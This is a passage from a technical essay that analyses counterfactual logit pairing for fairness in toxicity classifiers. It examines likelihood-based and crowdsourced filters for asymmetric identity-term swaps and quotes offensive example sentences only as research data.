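The right-hand side does not depend on the label of *x* or on whether the penalty covered it. (The 0.029 comes from a filtered model with λ = 1 and the 0.81 from one with λ = 5, but a heavier penalty should only have made the gap smaller.)

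### How a penalty on one sentence changes another

In the previous section's invented classifier, enforcing equality on the harmless pair left "That's so gay" with a high score. That worked because contempt was one of the classifier's inputs. A real network has to infer contempt from the words, including the identity term.

A small change to the example shows what can then go wrong. Let *v* be a one-number embedding, equal to 1 for "gay" and 0 for "straight". Let *c* be 1 if the surrounding words are "That's so …" and 0 if they are "Some people are …". The logit is

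$$g = -3 + v\,(w + 5c), \qquad w = 2$$

This gives the same four scores as before, but there are now two ways to equalise the harmless pair's scores. Reducing *w* to 0 removes the bias and keeps the insult detectable, while reducing *v* for "gay" to 0 makes the two words interchangeable everywhere.

Suppose the training data consist of "Some people are gay", labelled non-toxic and subject to the penalty, and "That's so gay", labelled toxic and exempt. Training adjusts *w* and the embedding of "gay" in very small steps and leaves the other numbers alone. The result depends on λ:

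| | *v* for "gay" | *w* | Score for "Some people are gay" | Score for "That's so gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| After training, λ = 1 | above 1 | 0 | 0.05 | close to 1 |
| After training, λ = 5 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With λ = 1, the classification loss on the insult is strong enough to keep *v* away from 0, so *w* shrinks instead. With λ = 5, the penalty pushes *v* to 0 first. Training stops there, although setting *w* to 0 and keeping *v* large would have given a lower total loss. The classifier can no longer detect the insult, even though the penalty never applied to the insult. The same thing happens at λ = 1 when there are ten harmless sentences for every insult.

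In this example, a developer could prevent the collapse by holding the embeddings fixed, so the penalty can change only *w*. That might help less in a real network, where later layers could merge the terms instead. Garg and colleagues did not offer a solution, but called for more research on enforcing equality for some counterfactuals and not others.

A more precise label would not solve this problem either, because it changes only which comments are exempt. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), a paper on detecting identity terms, used a separate label in Civil Comments for attacks on identity. In principle this improves on the toxicity label, since a comment that is toxic only because of its swearing would stay under the constraint. The stated rule generates swaps only for comments with an identity-attack score of 0.5 or more, but that would select the attacks themselves, so Klu and Sethi presumably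 meant scores below 0.5. They reported how often swaps changed the classifier's decisions overall, which does not show whether the exempted comments kept their scores.

### Models that represent words in context

The networks in this experiment are old, and current classifiers handle words differently. BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification, starts with one embedding per word and revises it at each layer according to the surrounding words. By the upper layers, "gay" in "That's so gay" and "gay" in "My brother is gay" have different representations. The penalty could therefore, in principle, equalise the scores of harmless sentences without affecting the score of the insult.

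Research on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts such a model to a task, gives some reason to expect the initial embeddings to converge less. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that it largely preserves the spatial arrangement of the original representations. But neither finding concerns a penalty for treating certain words differently. The top layers could also learn to ignore the identity term in every sentence, which would have the same effect as merging the embeddings.

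The direct evidence is mixed. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied the same filter to BERT, the gap on stereotyped sentences fell from 2.22 to 0.76 with training data from the social network Gab and from 0.96 to 0.56 with data from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The constraint again seems to have affected text it was meant to exempt, though less completely. But not all of those sentences are hateful, so some of the pairs are symmetric and the fall may be partly desirable.

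The gaps on non-toxic and toxic text can move in opposite directions. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) retrained a Dutch version of BERT on copies of posts with the identity terms swapped, using four methods to generate the copies. They tested it on short templates such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on the non-toxic templates, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on the toxic ones. They called the increase counterintuitive and suggested that unrealistic swaps might explain it.

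This rise is not evidence of success on asymmetric pairs, because "destroy" is hostile whichever group follows it. Bauer and colleagues also used augmentation rather than CLP, and they included hateful posts. Still, their model learned to ignore identity terms in harmless phrases without ignoring them in hostile ones, so the collapse in Garg and colleagues' networks is not inevitable. A proper test would apply the filter to a current model and measure the gap separately on toxic pairs that people have confirmed to be asymmetric.

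### What Google's library leaves to its users

CLP reached other developers through TensorFlow's Model Remediation library, whose documentation warns about asymmetric pairs without using the term. According to the guide, the method is not relevant where an identity term legitimately changes the prediction, such as in a classifier meant to detect whether a text refers to a particular group. The guide also warns that CLP may affect performance for some groups and recommends checking error rates separately. Radharapu adds that many swapped pairs may not need identical outputs, and that developers should work out which ones do based on the application and its potential effect on society.

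The most specific advice, in a TensorFlow tutorial, is to include only non-pejorative terms in the word list. The tutorial repeats Garg and colleagues' warning about harm to vulnerable groups. This advice rules out slurs but not words that are insulting only in some sentences, such as "gay", which is on the tutorial's own list. The tutorial's code also applies the penalty to both toxic and non-toxic comments, without the filter that Garg and colleagues tried.

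By default, the library deletes identity terms instead of swapping them, so "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man". Deletion can also create asymmetric pairs. "That's so gay" becomes "That's so", which contains no insult, but the penalty still pushes the classifier to score the two alike. Because the tutorial's penalty squares the difference between outputs, it pushes hardest on the pairs whose outputs differ most. These are likely to include asymmetric pairs if the classifier has learned to recognise an insult.

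Developers can exempt such pairs. They can write their own function for generating counterfactuals, and TensorFlow's *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset* shows that each pair can have its own weight, so a weight of zero would remove the penalty for that pair. The library does not help them decide which pairs to exempt. Its documentation recommends checking that the altered sentences make sense. The check is needed because, in the documentation's own example, a function meant to replace "man" with "woman" prints "I am a gay man" unchanged.

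The tutorial measures success by how often removing a gendered term changes the classifier's decision. This rate starts at about 13% for comments about women and 14% for comments about men, and CLP cuts both by about 90%. The measure counts every change as an error, including any correct ones, so a developer who followed the tutorial could not tell whether the classifier had lost its bias or its ability to recognise insults. A TensorFlow overview page describes the method as in theory agnostic to model architecture, which is true of the formula because it needs only two outputs to compare. But the architecture does affect whether an exempted pair keeps its different scores, as the merged embeddings show, and developers would have to test that for themselves.

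## Using sentence likelihood to find asymmetric pairs

A filter based on labels applies to a whole comment, so it constrains either all of the comment's swapped versions or none. In 2020, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed deciding separately for each swap, using the likelihood that a language model assigns to each version. Language models learn common stereotypes from their training text, so a sentence about terrorism should become less likely when another group's name replaces "Muslim". Under their proposal, such a drop is a sign that the swap has changed the meaning. They presented a revised version at a workshop on online abuse in August 2021.

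### How the filter works

A language model estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the sentence, and adding their logarithms gives its log-likelihood:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The model in both papers is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The filter has four steps:

1. Replace the identity term in a post with each of the other terms on a fixed list.
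2. Compute the log-likelihood of every version with GPT-2.
3. Discard every version that is less likely than the original.
4. Train the classifier with CLP, using only the versions that remain.

If *S*(*x*) is the set of all swapped versions of a post *x*, the set on which training enforces equality is

$$\Phi(x) = \{x' \in S(x) : P(x') \ge P(x)\}$$

The list has 77 terms, most of them from Dixon and colleagues and the rest from WordNet, a database of related words. It includes political groups such as "communist" and a few odd entries such as "ashen" and "deafen".

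The table below applies the filter to the post "Mexicans should go back to their countries", using invented log-likelihoods. Log-likelihoods are always negative, and a value closer to zero means a more likely sentence.

| Group named in the post | Log-likelihood (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mexicans (original) | −28.0 | |
| Immigrants | −25.5 | kept |
| Arabs | −27.4 | kept |
| Hispanics | −29.1 | discarded |
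| Women | −33.0 | discarded |

CLP would now compare the original only with the versions about immigrants and Arabs. In the 2021 paper, the penalty weight λ is 0.2.

The rule discards "women", as intended. But it has no margin, so it also discards "Hispanics" for a slightly lower likelihood, even though that version is just as hateful as the original.

Unlike Garg and colleagues' filter, this one needs no labels, so it can work on unlabelled text, and it constrains hateful posts as well as harmless ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues objected that a penalty on harmless posts alone does nothing for groups whose names appear mostly in hate speech, and that it includes nonsensical swaps, which add noise to training.

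### Ranks in two million posts

Before training any classifier, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested how strongly posts depend on the group they mention. They took about 2 million posts from Gab, a far-right social network, each naming exactly one listed group. They ranked every post by likelihood among 64 swapped versions and treated a high rank for the original as evidence of stereotyped content.

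The original term ranked first in 2.9% of posts and in the top tenth in 13.9%, a small excess over the roughly 1.5% and 10% expected if the 65 candidates were in random order. If every post fitted either its original group alone or all groups equally well, the first kind would need to make up only about 1.4% of posts to produce the 2.9% figure.

Even this excess need not come from stereotypes. GPT-2 assigns more probability to common words, and people on Gab presumably also use common words more often, so the original term would rank better than chance even in posts with no stereotype. Word frequency may also explain why average ranks varied widely between terms, with a standard deviation of 15 places, since a common word like "white" would tend to rank above a rare one like "Taoist" in almost any sentence. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attributed this variation to different amounts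 of stereotyping.

The number of swapped versions the filter exempts depends on the original term's rank. If the original term ranks first, no swapped version is left to compare, so CLP ignores the post. In the 86% of posts where the original ranks outside the top tenth, the constraint still applies to at least six swapped versions.

In 86% of posts where the original ranked second, the top-ranked term came from the same social category, such as race or gender. This result suggested a simpler filter that swaps terms only within a category. Grammar may explain part of the result, though, since "man" can grammatically replace "woman" but "deaf" usually cannot.

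### Checks by human readers

The 2021 paper added two checks by human readers. In the first, three annotators read 500 posts with the identity term removed. The original term had ranked first in all of these posts. The annotators chose the right term from four options 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

This shows that the wording of these posts reveals the group, but a post can do that without expressing a stereotype. One of the paper's examples refers to Israel and a conspiracy "to deny Jews their land", and the mention of Israel is enough to suggest "Jews". In another example, a racist post uses a slur for Black people and accuses them of stealing land from "Whites". The slur was not on the list, so the program swapped "Whites", the supposed victims, and left the slur in place.

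The second check is closer to what the filter does. Annotators saw 250 posts, each with two possible swaps, and chose the swap that better preserved both the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. Their choices matched GPT-2's 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. After correcting for chance, agreement with GPT-2 was about 0.26 out of 1, while agreement among the annotators was 0.71. The annotators therefore mostly agreed on which swap was better, but GPT-2's ranking only partly matched their choices.

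The question also combined two properties that don't always go together, and it forced annotators to choose between the swaps even when both or neither preserved the hate speech. The annotators had experience annotating hate speech and had not seen these posts before, but they had co-written the paper and knew what the method was supposed to show.

### Comparison with simpler filters

The first classifier experiment, in the 2020 paper, used a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes text in both directions. The table gives its results on Stormfront posts. F1 is out of 100. One CTF gap comes from stereotyped sentences and the other from neutral templates such as "You are a [adjective] [identity term]".

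| Method | F1 | Gap, stereotyped sentences | Gap, neutral templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 53.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Blindness | 50.63 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| CLP, non-hateful posts only | 46.76 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| CLP, same category | 46.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLP, likelihood filter | 49.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The likelihood filter had the smallest gaps and lost less accuracy than the other versions of CLP. But its F1 was still almost four points below the unmodified classifier's, and blindness did slightly better.

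For the second experiment, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues switched to BERT and used 27,557 posts from Gab, 8% of them hateful, and 10,944 from Stormfront, 11% of them hateful. They also added two comparisons, one replacing the identity term with random words and the other replacing it with the ten most similar terms according to GloVe, a set of fixed embeddings based on which words usually appear near each other.

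| Method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Stereotyped gap, Gab | Stereotyped gap, Stormfront | Neutral gap, Gab | Neutral gap, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 73.30 | 78.52 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| Blindness | 71.24 | 70.91 | 1.78 | 0.96 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| CLP, same category | 62.10 | 80.31 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 2.24 | 1.06 |
| CLP, random words | 66.45 | 80.62 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
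| CLP, GloVe | 68.50 | 79.28 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| CLP, non-hateful posts only | 70.02 | 77.62 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| CLP, likelihood filter | 73.31 | 81.99 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Here the likelihood filter did best in every column, with no loss of F1 on Gab and a gain of 3.5 points on Stormfront.

Both of the simpler similarity filters ignore the rest of the sentence. Swapping only within a category prevents "Mexicans" from being swapped with "women", but it still allows "gay" to become "straight" in "That's so gay", and "black" to become "white" in "black power". GloVe gives "gay" the same ten neighbours in "That's so gay" as in "My brother is gay". Neither filter can distinguish these two uses of "gay", which probably explains their weaker results.

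The results for random words are harder to explain, because this method does not use similarity, yet it had a higher F1 than the same-category filter on both collections and almost the same gaps as GloVe on Gab. Some of the benefit of CLP in this experiment may therefore have come from making the classifier less sensitive to any single word. The likelihood filter did better than random words, but not necessarily because it identified asymmetric pairs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attributed the higher F1 to removing noisy synthetic text, and a filter that removed only nonsense such as "black house" might achieve much of the same gain.

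The figures for blindness look wrong. The method removes the gap for listed terms by design, yet its gap on neutral templates equals the unmodified classifier's on both collections. The test sentences may not have gone through the replacement step.

Error rates moved in the same direction as in Garg and colleagues' experiments. On New York Times articles, which the paper treated as free of hate speech, the likelihood filter reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates across groups from 6.6 to 2.4 after training on Gab, and from 11.5 to 2.0 after training on Stormfront. The standard deviation of true positive rates fell only slightly on Gab, from 38.3 to 37.5, and rose on Stormfront, from 40.8 to 42.8. The filter made false positive rates more even across groups but not true positive rates, although exempting asymmetric pairs should help prevent missed attacks.

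### Opposite standards of success

The two papers interpret the gap on stereotyped sentences in opposite ways. Both took these sentences from *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) and replaced the original group with terms from their own list. Of the two, the 2020 paper called the resulting pairs asymmetric and expected a fair classifier to have a larger gap on them than on neutral templates, but the gap was 0.04 on both. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues explained this partly by noting that stereotypes are not always hateful.

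The 2021 paper used the same source but counted a smaller gap as fairer. By the earlier standard, which favored a larger gap on stereotyped sentences, the likelihood filter would rank last, since it had the smallest gap on them in both collections. It also narrowed the gap on these sentences at least as much as on neutral ones, by 66% against 56% on Gab and by 56% against 54% on Stormfront. An effective exemption should have preserved more of the gap between stereotyped sentences and their swapped versions.

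However, the explanation from 2020 is reasonable. StereoSet includes sentences such as "The chef made delicious food", for which a small gap is correct, so a test on StereoSet cannot show whether the classifier still separates hateful sentences from harmless swapped versions. Testing this would require pairs that people have labelled for hate speech.

The measure is also unclear. The 2021 paper gives a formula that adds up absolute differences between logits, but its appendix describes an average of cosine similarities between pairs of outputs, so a lower figure would mean a less consistent classifier. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and cosine distance cannot exceed 2, but the table contains a gap of 2.24, so the figures are probably average differences in logits.

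If the gap is measured on logits, a classifier can reduce it just by becoming less confident. Halving every logit halves the gap but changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5. CLP encourages smaller logits because they reduce the penalty, so some of the improvement in the table may reflect lower confidence. The 2020 paper defined the gap using the classifier's outputs, so its figures are not comparable with those for BERT.

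### StereoSet and its critics

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also cited StereoSet as evidence that GPT-2 can detect stereotypes. To build it, Nadeem and colleagues asked American crowdworkers to write a sentence about a group with a blank in it, then fill the blank with a stereotype, an "anti-stereotype" and an unrelated word. One example is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". In other items, the options were whole sentences that might come next. StereoSet has 16,995 items about 321 groups, professions and other targets.

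In the fill-in-the-blank items, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the stereotype to the anti-stereotype 60.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The largest version tested scored 63.9%. These figures show that the models have stereotyped preferences, but a detector that is wrong almost 40% of the time is not very reliable.

The items also compare different descriptions of the same group, whereas the likelihood filter compares different groups with the same description. A model could assign "Muslims are terrorists" a higher likelihood than "Muslims are pacifists" without assigning it a higher likelihood than "Protestants are terrorists". For "Muslim", a combination of BERT and two larger versions of GPT-2 scored the stereotype higher only 46.6% of the time, even though "terrorist" appeared in a fifth of the stereotypes. Nadeem and colleagues could not explain this result, which concerns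 the association that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use as their main example.

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested whether such preferences depend on the group at all. For example, they compared a model's preference between "All women are lazy" and "All women are diligent" with its preference between the same sentences about men. Changing the group made little difference, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 between the preferences for the original and substitute groups. Word frequency explained some of this, since the stereotyped words tended to be more common.

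Pikuliak and colleagues then subtracted the preference for the substitute group from the preference for the original group. The average difference in log-probability was positive on all of their English data from StereoSet, ranging from 0.10 to 0.25. If the logarithms are natural, naming the original group instead of the substitute raised the odds of the stereotyped word over its alternative by only about 10% to 28%. Unlike GPT-2, the models in these tests fill gaps using the words on both sides, but the result suggests that the likelihood filter depends on a weak signal. The difference in frequency between two identity terms can easily be larger.

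The quality of the sentences is another problem. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined random samples from StereoSet and three similar collections. In the StereoSet sample, only 6% of the fill-in-the-blank items and none of the items with follow-on sentences were free of the faults they looked for. The paper's title comes from an item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, which begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and continues with two sentences about an exchange student.

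Other items state facts, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, or compare unrelated things. Some of these faults matter only for the original task of comparing descriptions, but others also affect swaps. Replacing the group in the salmon item produces nonsense sentences like "I really like Muslim salmon". A classifier's gap on such pairs reveals little about how it treats stereotypes.

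Researchers still use the collection. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls it a foundational work and uses it to look for the parts of a model that encode stereotypes.

### Dependence on the version in the data

Better test sentences would not fix a flaw in the rule itself. For any two versions of a sentence, at least one is as likely as the other. The filter discards a swap only if it lowers the likelihood, so its decision about a pair depends on which version someone happened to write:

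| Version in the training data | Does CLP constrain the pair? |
|---|---|
| Only the more likely one | No |
| Only the less likely one | Yes |
| Both | Yes |

The filter can treat the same two sentences differently depending on which one is in the dataset, even though that cannot affect whether they deserve different labels. In the invented example, it exempts the pair "Mexicans" and "women" when the post is about Mexicans. If the post had been about women, every other version in the table would have been more likely than the original, so the filter would have kept them all, including the hateful version about Mexicans. CLP would then have pulled the two scores together.

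Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues came close to acknowledging this in a table that compares their method with Garg and colleagues' filter. They list as an improvement that their method equalises outputs for posts and "their more stereotypical counterfactuals". But the method should exempt such a pair when the original is harmless and the more stereotypical version is hateful.

One can defend the rule with the argument about numbers that Garg and colleagues gave for their own filter. If that argument holds, real data mostly contain the more likely version of a pair, so the filter exempts the pair. The results from Gab weaken this defence, because 97% of posts had at least one version with a GPT-2 likelihood at least as high as the original's. If a stereotyped post is among them, the filter exempts it from only some comparisons, and a version kept because it contains a common word may be harmless.

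A symmetric rule would remove the dependence on the original. For example, training could enforce equality only if the two log-likelihoods differ by no more than some tolerance τ:

$$|\log P(x) - \log P(x')| \le \tau$$

With τ = 3 in the invented example, a post about Mexicans would have the versions about immigrants, Arabs and Hispanics as counterparts, but a post about women would not have the version about Mexicans as one. This rule also fits the 2021 paper's description of filtering swaps by their "difference in likelihood" better than the paper's own formula does. But choosing τ sensibly requires a set of pairs whose correct treatment is already known.

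### Corrections for word frequency and length

A symmetric rule would still compare the wrong quantity if the likelihoods mainly reflect how common each identity term is. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally good English, but a language model will probably assign a lower likelihood to the second because "Tuvalu" is rare. They used a score called SLOR, which subtracts the log-probability that the words would have on their own and then divides by the length of the sentence:

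$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{\log P(x) - \log P_u(x)}{|x|}$$

Here *P*<sub>u</sub>(*x*) is the product of the frequencies of the words in *x*. Two swapped versions of equal length differ only in the identity term, so the other word frequencies cancel. Comparing their SLOR scores is therefore equivalent to comparing log *P*(*x*) − log *p*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) is the frequency of the identity term *t*.

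The correction can reverse a decision, as these invented figures for "A Muslim just got on my flight, say your prayers" show:

| Version | log *P*(*x*) | log *p*(*t*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim (original) | −41.0 | −10.0 | −31.0 |
| Woman | −39.5 | −7.5 | −32.0 |

The original rule keeps the version about a woman because "woman" is a much more common word. After the correction, that version is less likely than the original sentence, so the filter discards it. This is the right result if the version about Muslims is hateful and the version about a woman is only an odd joke.

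Sentence length matters less when comparing swaps than when comparing unrelated sentences, but it can still affect the scores of multiword terms such as "Middle Eastern". *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) notes that total log-probability tends to fall as a sentence gets longer. Nadeem and colleagues averaged it over words or parts of words, while Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the total. Averaging can instead favor the longer sentence. If a swap adds one word to a ten-word sentence and lowers the total from −40 to −42, the average rises from −4.0 to −3.8, so the less likely version scores higher.

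Another score, PenLP, divides a sentence's total log probability by an adjustable power of its length. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), PenLP was better than SLOR at predicting how natural people find a sentence when researchers used early transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2. But PenLP corrects only for length, so it would not remove the advantage of common identity terms and is not necessarily the better score for comparing groups.

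*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) makes a related correction. Its paired sentences about stereotypes differ only in the group they name, and it scores only the shared words, given the words that name the group. Since the likelihood of a sentence is the probability of the term multiplied by the probability of the rest given that term, this has roughly the same effect as subtracting log *p*(*t*). Nangia and colleagues used models such as BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, and knew of no practical way to do the same with left-to-right models like GPT-2.

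With this correction, three models scored the more stereotyped sentence higher in 60.5% to 67.0% of pairs, and in 71.4% to 75.2% of those about religion. The sentence about the stereotyped group still tends to score higher, but not often enough to decide individual cases reliably. Blodgett and colleagues found faults in 97% of the pairs they sampled from this collection, so these percentages are uncertain.

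### Likelihood and meaning

However it is corrected, likelihood does not measure whether two sentences deserve the same label. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) models a sentence's probability as depending on how likely people are to express its message and whether it is grammatical. "He went to the store" is more likely than "Cordelia went to the store" because people more often have reason to say the first.

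Researchers can use likelihood to test grammar by comparing sentences with almost the same message. Swapping an identity term changes the message by design, so a difference in likelihood mostly reflects how often people write such things about each group. Likelihood is not fully reliable even for testing grammar. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

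Differences in likelihood therefore don't always match differences in the correct label. "Jews are subhuman" is probably more likely than "Taoists are subhuman", because people have written the first far more often, but both are plainly hate speech. A language model might also assign about the same likelihood to "black power" and "white power", even though their toxicity labels differ.

### The case for using a biased model

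Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues defended their reliance on GPT-2's stereotypes. Most fairness research tries to remove such biases from language models, but they wanted to use the biases to identify stereotyped or conspiratorial hate speech, so that classifiers could learn the associations and protect the groups concerned. The defence is sound in principle, because knowing about a stereotype is different from endorsing it. A moderator also has to know that people associate Muslims with terrorism to understand the joke about the flight.

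However, the method needs a model that has learned the relevant stereotypes. A developer who replaced GPT-2 with a model free of them would lose the signal, and a model trained on text from one country may not reflect the stereotypes of another. The method would also miss new conspiracy theories until they appeared in the model's training data.

The uncorrected filter would also grant fewer exemptions to posts about groups with rare names. Most terms on the list are more common than "Sikhs", for example, so a post about Sikhs will usually have many versions that are more likely than the original. Because the filter keeps those versions, CLP pulls the score of an attack aimed specifically at Sikhs towards the scores of sentences about men or Americans, some of which may be harmless. Posts that name women or white people have fewer such versions, so they face fewer constraints. If exemptions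 help a classifier recognise attacks on a group, the filter would help least with the groups that people mention least often.

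## Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

Sentence likelihood is a proxy for whether a moderator should treat two comments alike, which people can judge directly. Dorner and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make this judgement and trained a model to predict their answers, so that CLP could skip the pairs people would exempt from equal treatment. The workers often disagreed, and the model missed more than half of the pairs it needed to find.

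### From comments to pairs to answers

The pipeline rewrites comments from Civil Comments in three ways. The first is word replacement, which works as before but with a much longer list of terms than Garg and colleagues used. The second is style transfer, which uses two neural networks. One masks words in a comment until it no longer detects a mention of the group, and the other fills the gaps with text about a different group. The third uses GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to rewrite the comment or repair the result of a word replacement. Of the 100,000 pairs in the pool, 15,000 came from GPT-3 and the rest came in equal parts from the other two methods.

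For some of the pairs, workers in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged whether the average American would think it unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Only the answer that both comments should be treated the same way counted as a vote for equal treatment.

Pilot runs had attracted bots and careless workers, so Dorner and colleagues added an entry test in which workers had to get nine of ten fairly obvious pairs right. The test may also have excluded people with unusual views about fairness, although it used only pairs for which at least eight of ten earlier workers had given the intended answer.

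Having people judge all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so the pairs were selected by active learning. In each of six rounds, one worker judged each of the 1,000 pairs for which the model's predictions were least certain, and the model was trained on the answers. This produced 5,490 usable answers. In earlier simulations where 30% of answers were wrong, collecting one answer per pair had worked about as well as collecting three answers per pair for a third as many pairs.

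The resulting detector is a BERT model that takes both comments as input and estimates the probability that they need not be treated alike. If that probability exceeds a threshold *t*, the detector flags the pair and CLP ignores it.

### How many pairs the detector finds

For testing, five workers judged each of 500 randomly chosen pairs. A majority required equal treatment for 394 pairs (78.8%) and allowed unequal treatment for the other 106. The table shows the detector's results at three thresholds, with the last two columns calculated from the reported rates.

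| Threshold *t* | Unequal pairs found | Equal pairs wrongly flagged | Pairs flagged out of 500 | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.6% | 4.5% | 48 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 7.0% | 65 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 46.6% | 13.2% | 101 | 51% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on equal and unequal pairs, reached 66.7% at the lowest threshold, compared with 50% for guessing. But about half of the pairs it flagged as unequal at that threshold were false alarms, because equal pairs are almost four times as common as unequal ones. Ordinary accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% from labeling every pair equal. Another version, retrained on all the answers at once, found 64% of the unequal pairs at *t* = 0.1, but by the same calculation 69% of its flags were false alarms.

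The problem gets worse when unequal pairs are rarer. Dorner and colleagues also collected nine judgements on each of 720 pairs that only swapped men with women, Christians with Muslims or black people with white people. A majority allowed unequal treatment for 3.9% of these pairs. At *t* = 0.5 the detector found 19% of the unequal pairs, and about six in seven of its flags were false alarms. The 500 pairs also included swaps between different kinds of group, such as "boys" and "Hindus", which probably explains much of the difference.

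The 106 unequal pairs mix asymmetric counterfactuals with invalid swaps. GPT-3 sometimes produced a sentence unrelated to the original, and workers could reasonably allow a moderator to treat the two differently. The detector learned to flag both kinds of pair, so the figures above do not measure its detection of asymmetric counterfactuals alone.

### Why filtering made so little difference

Dorner and colleagues then trained toxicity classifiers with CLP at λ = 5, with and without the detector at *t* = 0.5. They measured fairness as the share of the 394 equal pairs for which a classifier made the same decision on both comments. To test the effect of a worse pool, they also added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a random toxic comment with a random non-toxic one.

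| Pairs used for CLP | Balanced accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2 | 95.8 |
| Whole pool | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| Whole pool, filtered | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Whole pool plus 10,000 bad pairs | 71.1 | 97.8 |
| Whole pool plus 10,000 bad pairs, filtered | 79.3 | 98.7 |

Filtering the ordinary pool left accuracy unchanged and raised fairness by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. With the bad pairs, filtering raised accuracy by about eight points. Dorner and colleagues suggested that filtering did little for the ordinary pool because the detector misses most unequal pairs, and because most pairs deserve equal treatment anyway, so even a perfect filter might not help much.

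The first reason is sound. If the 500 test pairs are typical, filtering at *t* = 0.5 reduces the share of unequal pairs in the pool from 21% to only 17%. The two classifiers therefore trained on nearly the same mixture, so the experiment could reveal little about the effect of exempting asymmetric pairs.

Dorner and colleagues also tested a perfect filter, using artificial rules in place of human judgement. Under a rule that only word-replacement pairs deserved equal treatment, more than half of the pool did not qualify, and perfect filtering raised balanced accuracy from 85.6 to 87.5. When the rule instead accepted any swap within a category such as religion, balanced accuracy rose from 85.6 to 86.6 but fairness fell slightly. A perfect filter can therefore help, but neither rule resembles the workers' judgements closely enough to predict the filter's effect on real asymmetric pairs.

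A third explanation, which Dorner and colleagues did not discuss, is the choice of measures. The fairness score leaves out the 106 unequal pairs, where a good exemption should make the most difference. Balanced accuracy covers ordinary comments, few of which are likely to have a close asymmetric counterpart in the test data. A classifier could therefore lose the ability to tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight" without either number changing much. A direct test could use the workers' one-way answers, which identify the comment a moderator could more easily justify deleting. A good classifier should give that comment the higher score.

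The exemptions also may not have stopped the classifier from treating the exempted pairs equally, as happened when Garg and colleagues exempted toxic comments. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 removed 23% of the pool, yet accuracy stayed at 85.9 and fairness at 97.1. This suggests the remaining pairs were enough to make the classifier ignore identity terms nearly everywhere.

The planted pairs are weak evidence that the filter works, because two unrelated comments are much easier to recognise as a bad pair than two sentences that differ by one word. The accuracy of 71.1 is also an average over five training runs with a margin of error of 17.4 points, so the true gain from filtering could be much smaller or larger than eight points. Filtering still left accuracy 6.6 points below that of the ordinary pool. The planted pairs raised the fairness score while lowering accuracy, because a classifier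 that distinguishes less between comments is more consistent.

### Asking separate questions

Fryer and colleagues asked workers four questions about each pair: whether the rewritten comment is fluent and consistent, whether it still refers to the original group, whether it deserves the same label, and how close it is in meaning to the original. The answers can distinguish a broken rewrite from a sound one that deserves a different label, which a single question about equal treatment cannot do. For example, a rewritten comment claiming that Christians want to impose sharia law is inconsistent, whatever its label.

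Raters' answers to the four questions can still be the same for an invalid swap as for an asymmetric counterfactual. One example in their instructions changes "Can't trust a Christian, they don't have morals" into the same remark about a velociraptor. The new sentence is fluent, no longer mentions Christians and deserves a different label, but the swap is invalid because the remark is no longer about a social group. A fifth question, asking whether the new sentence is about a social group, would distinguish the two cases.

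Three of the paper's authors rated rewrites of 200 non-toxic comments about Islam. Two raters judged each one, and the third settled disagreements.

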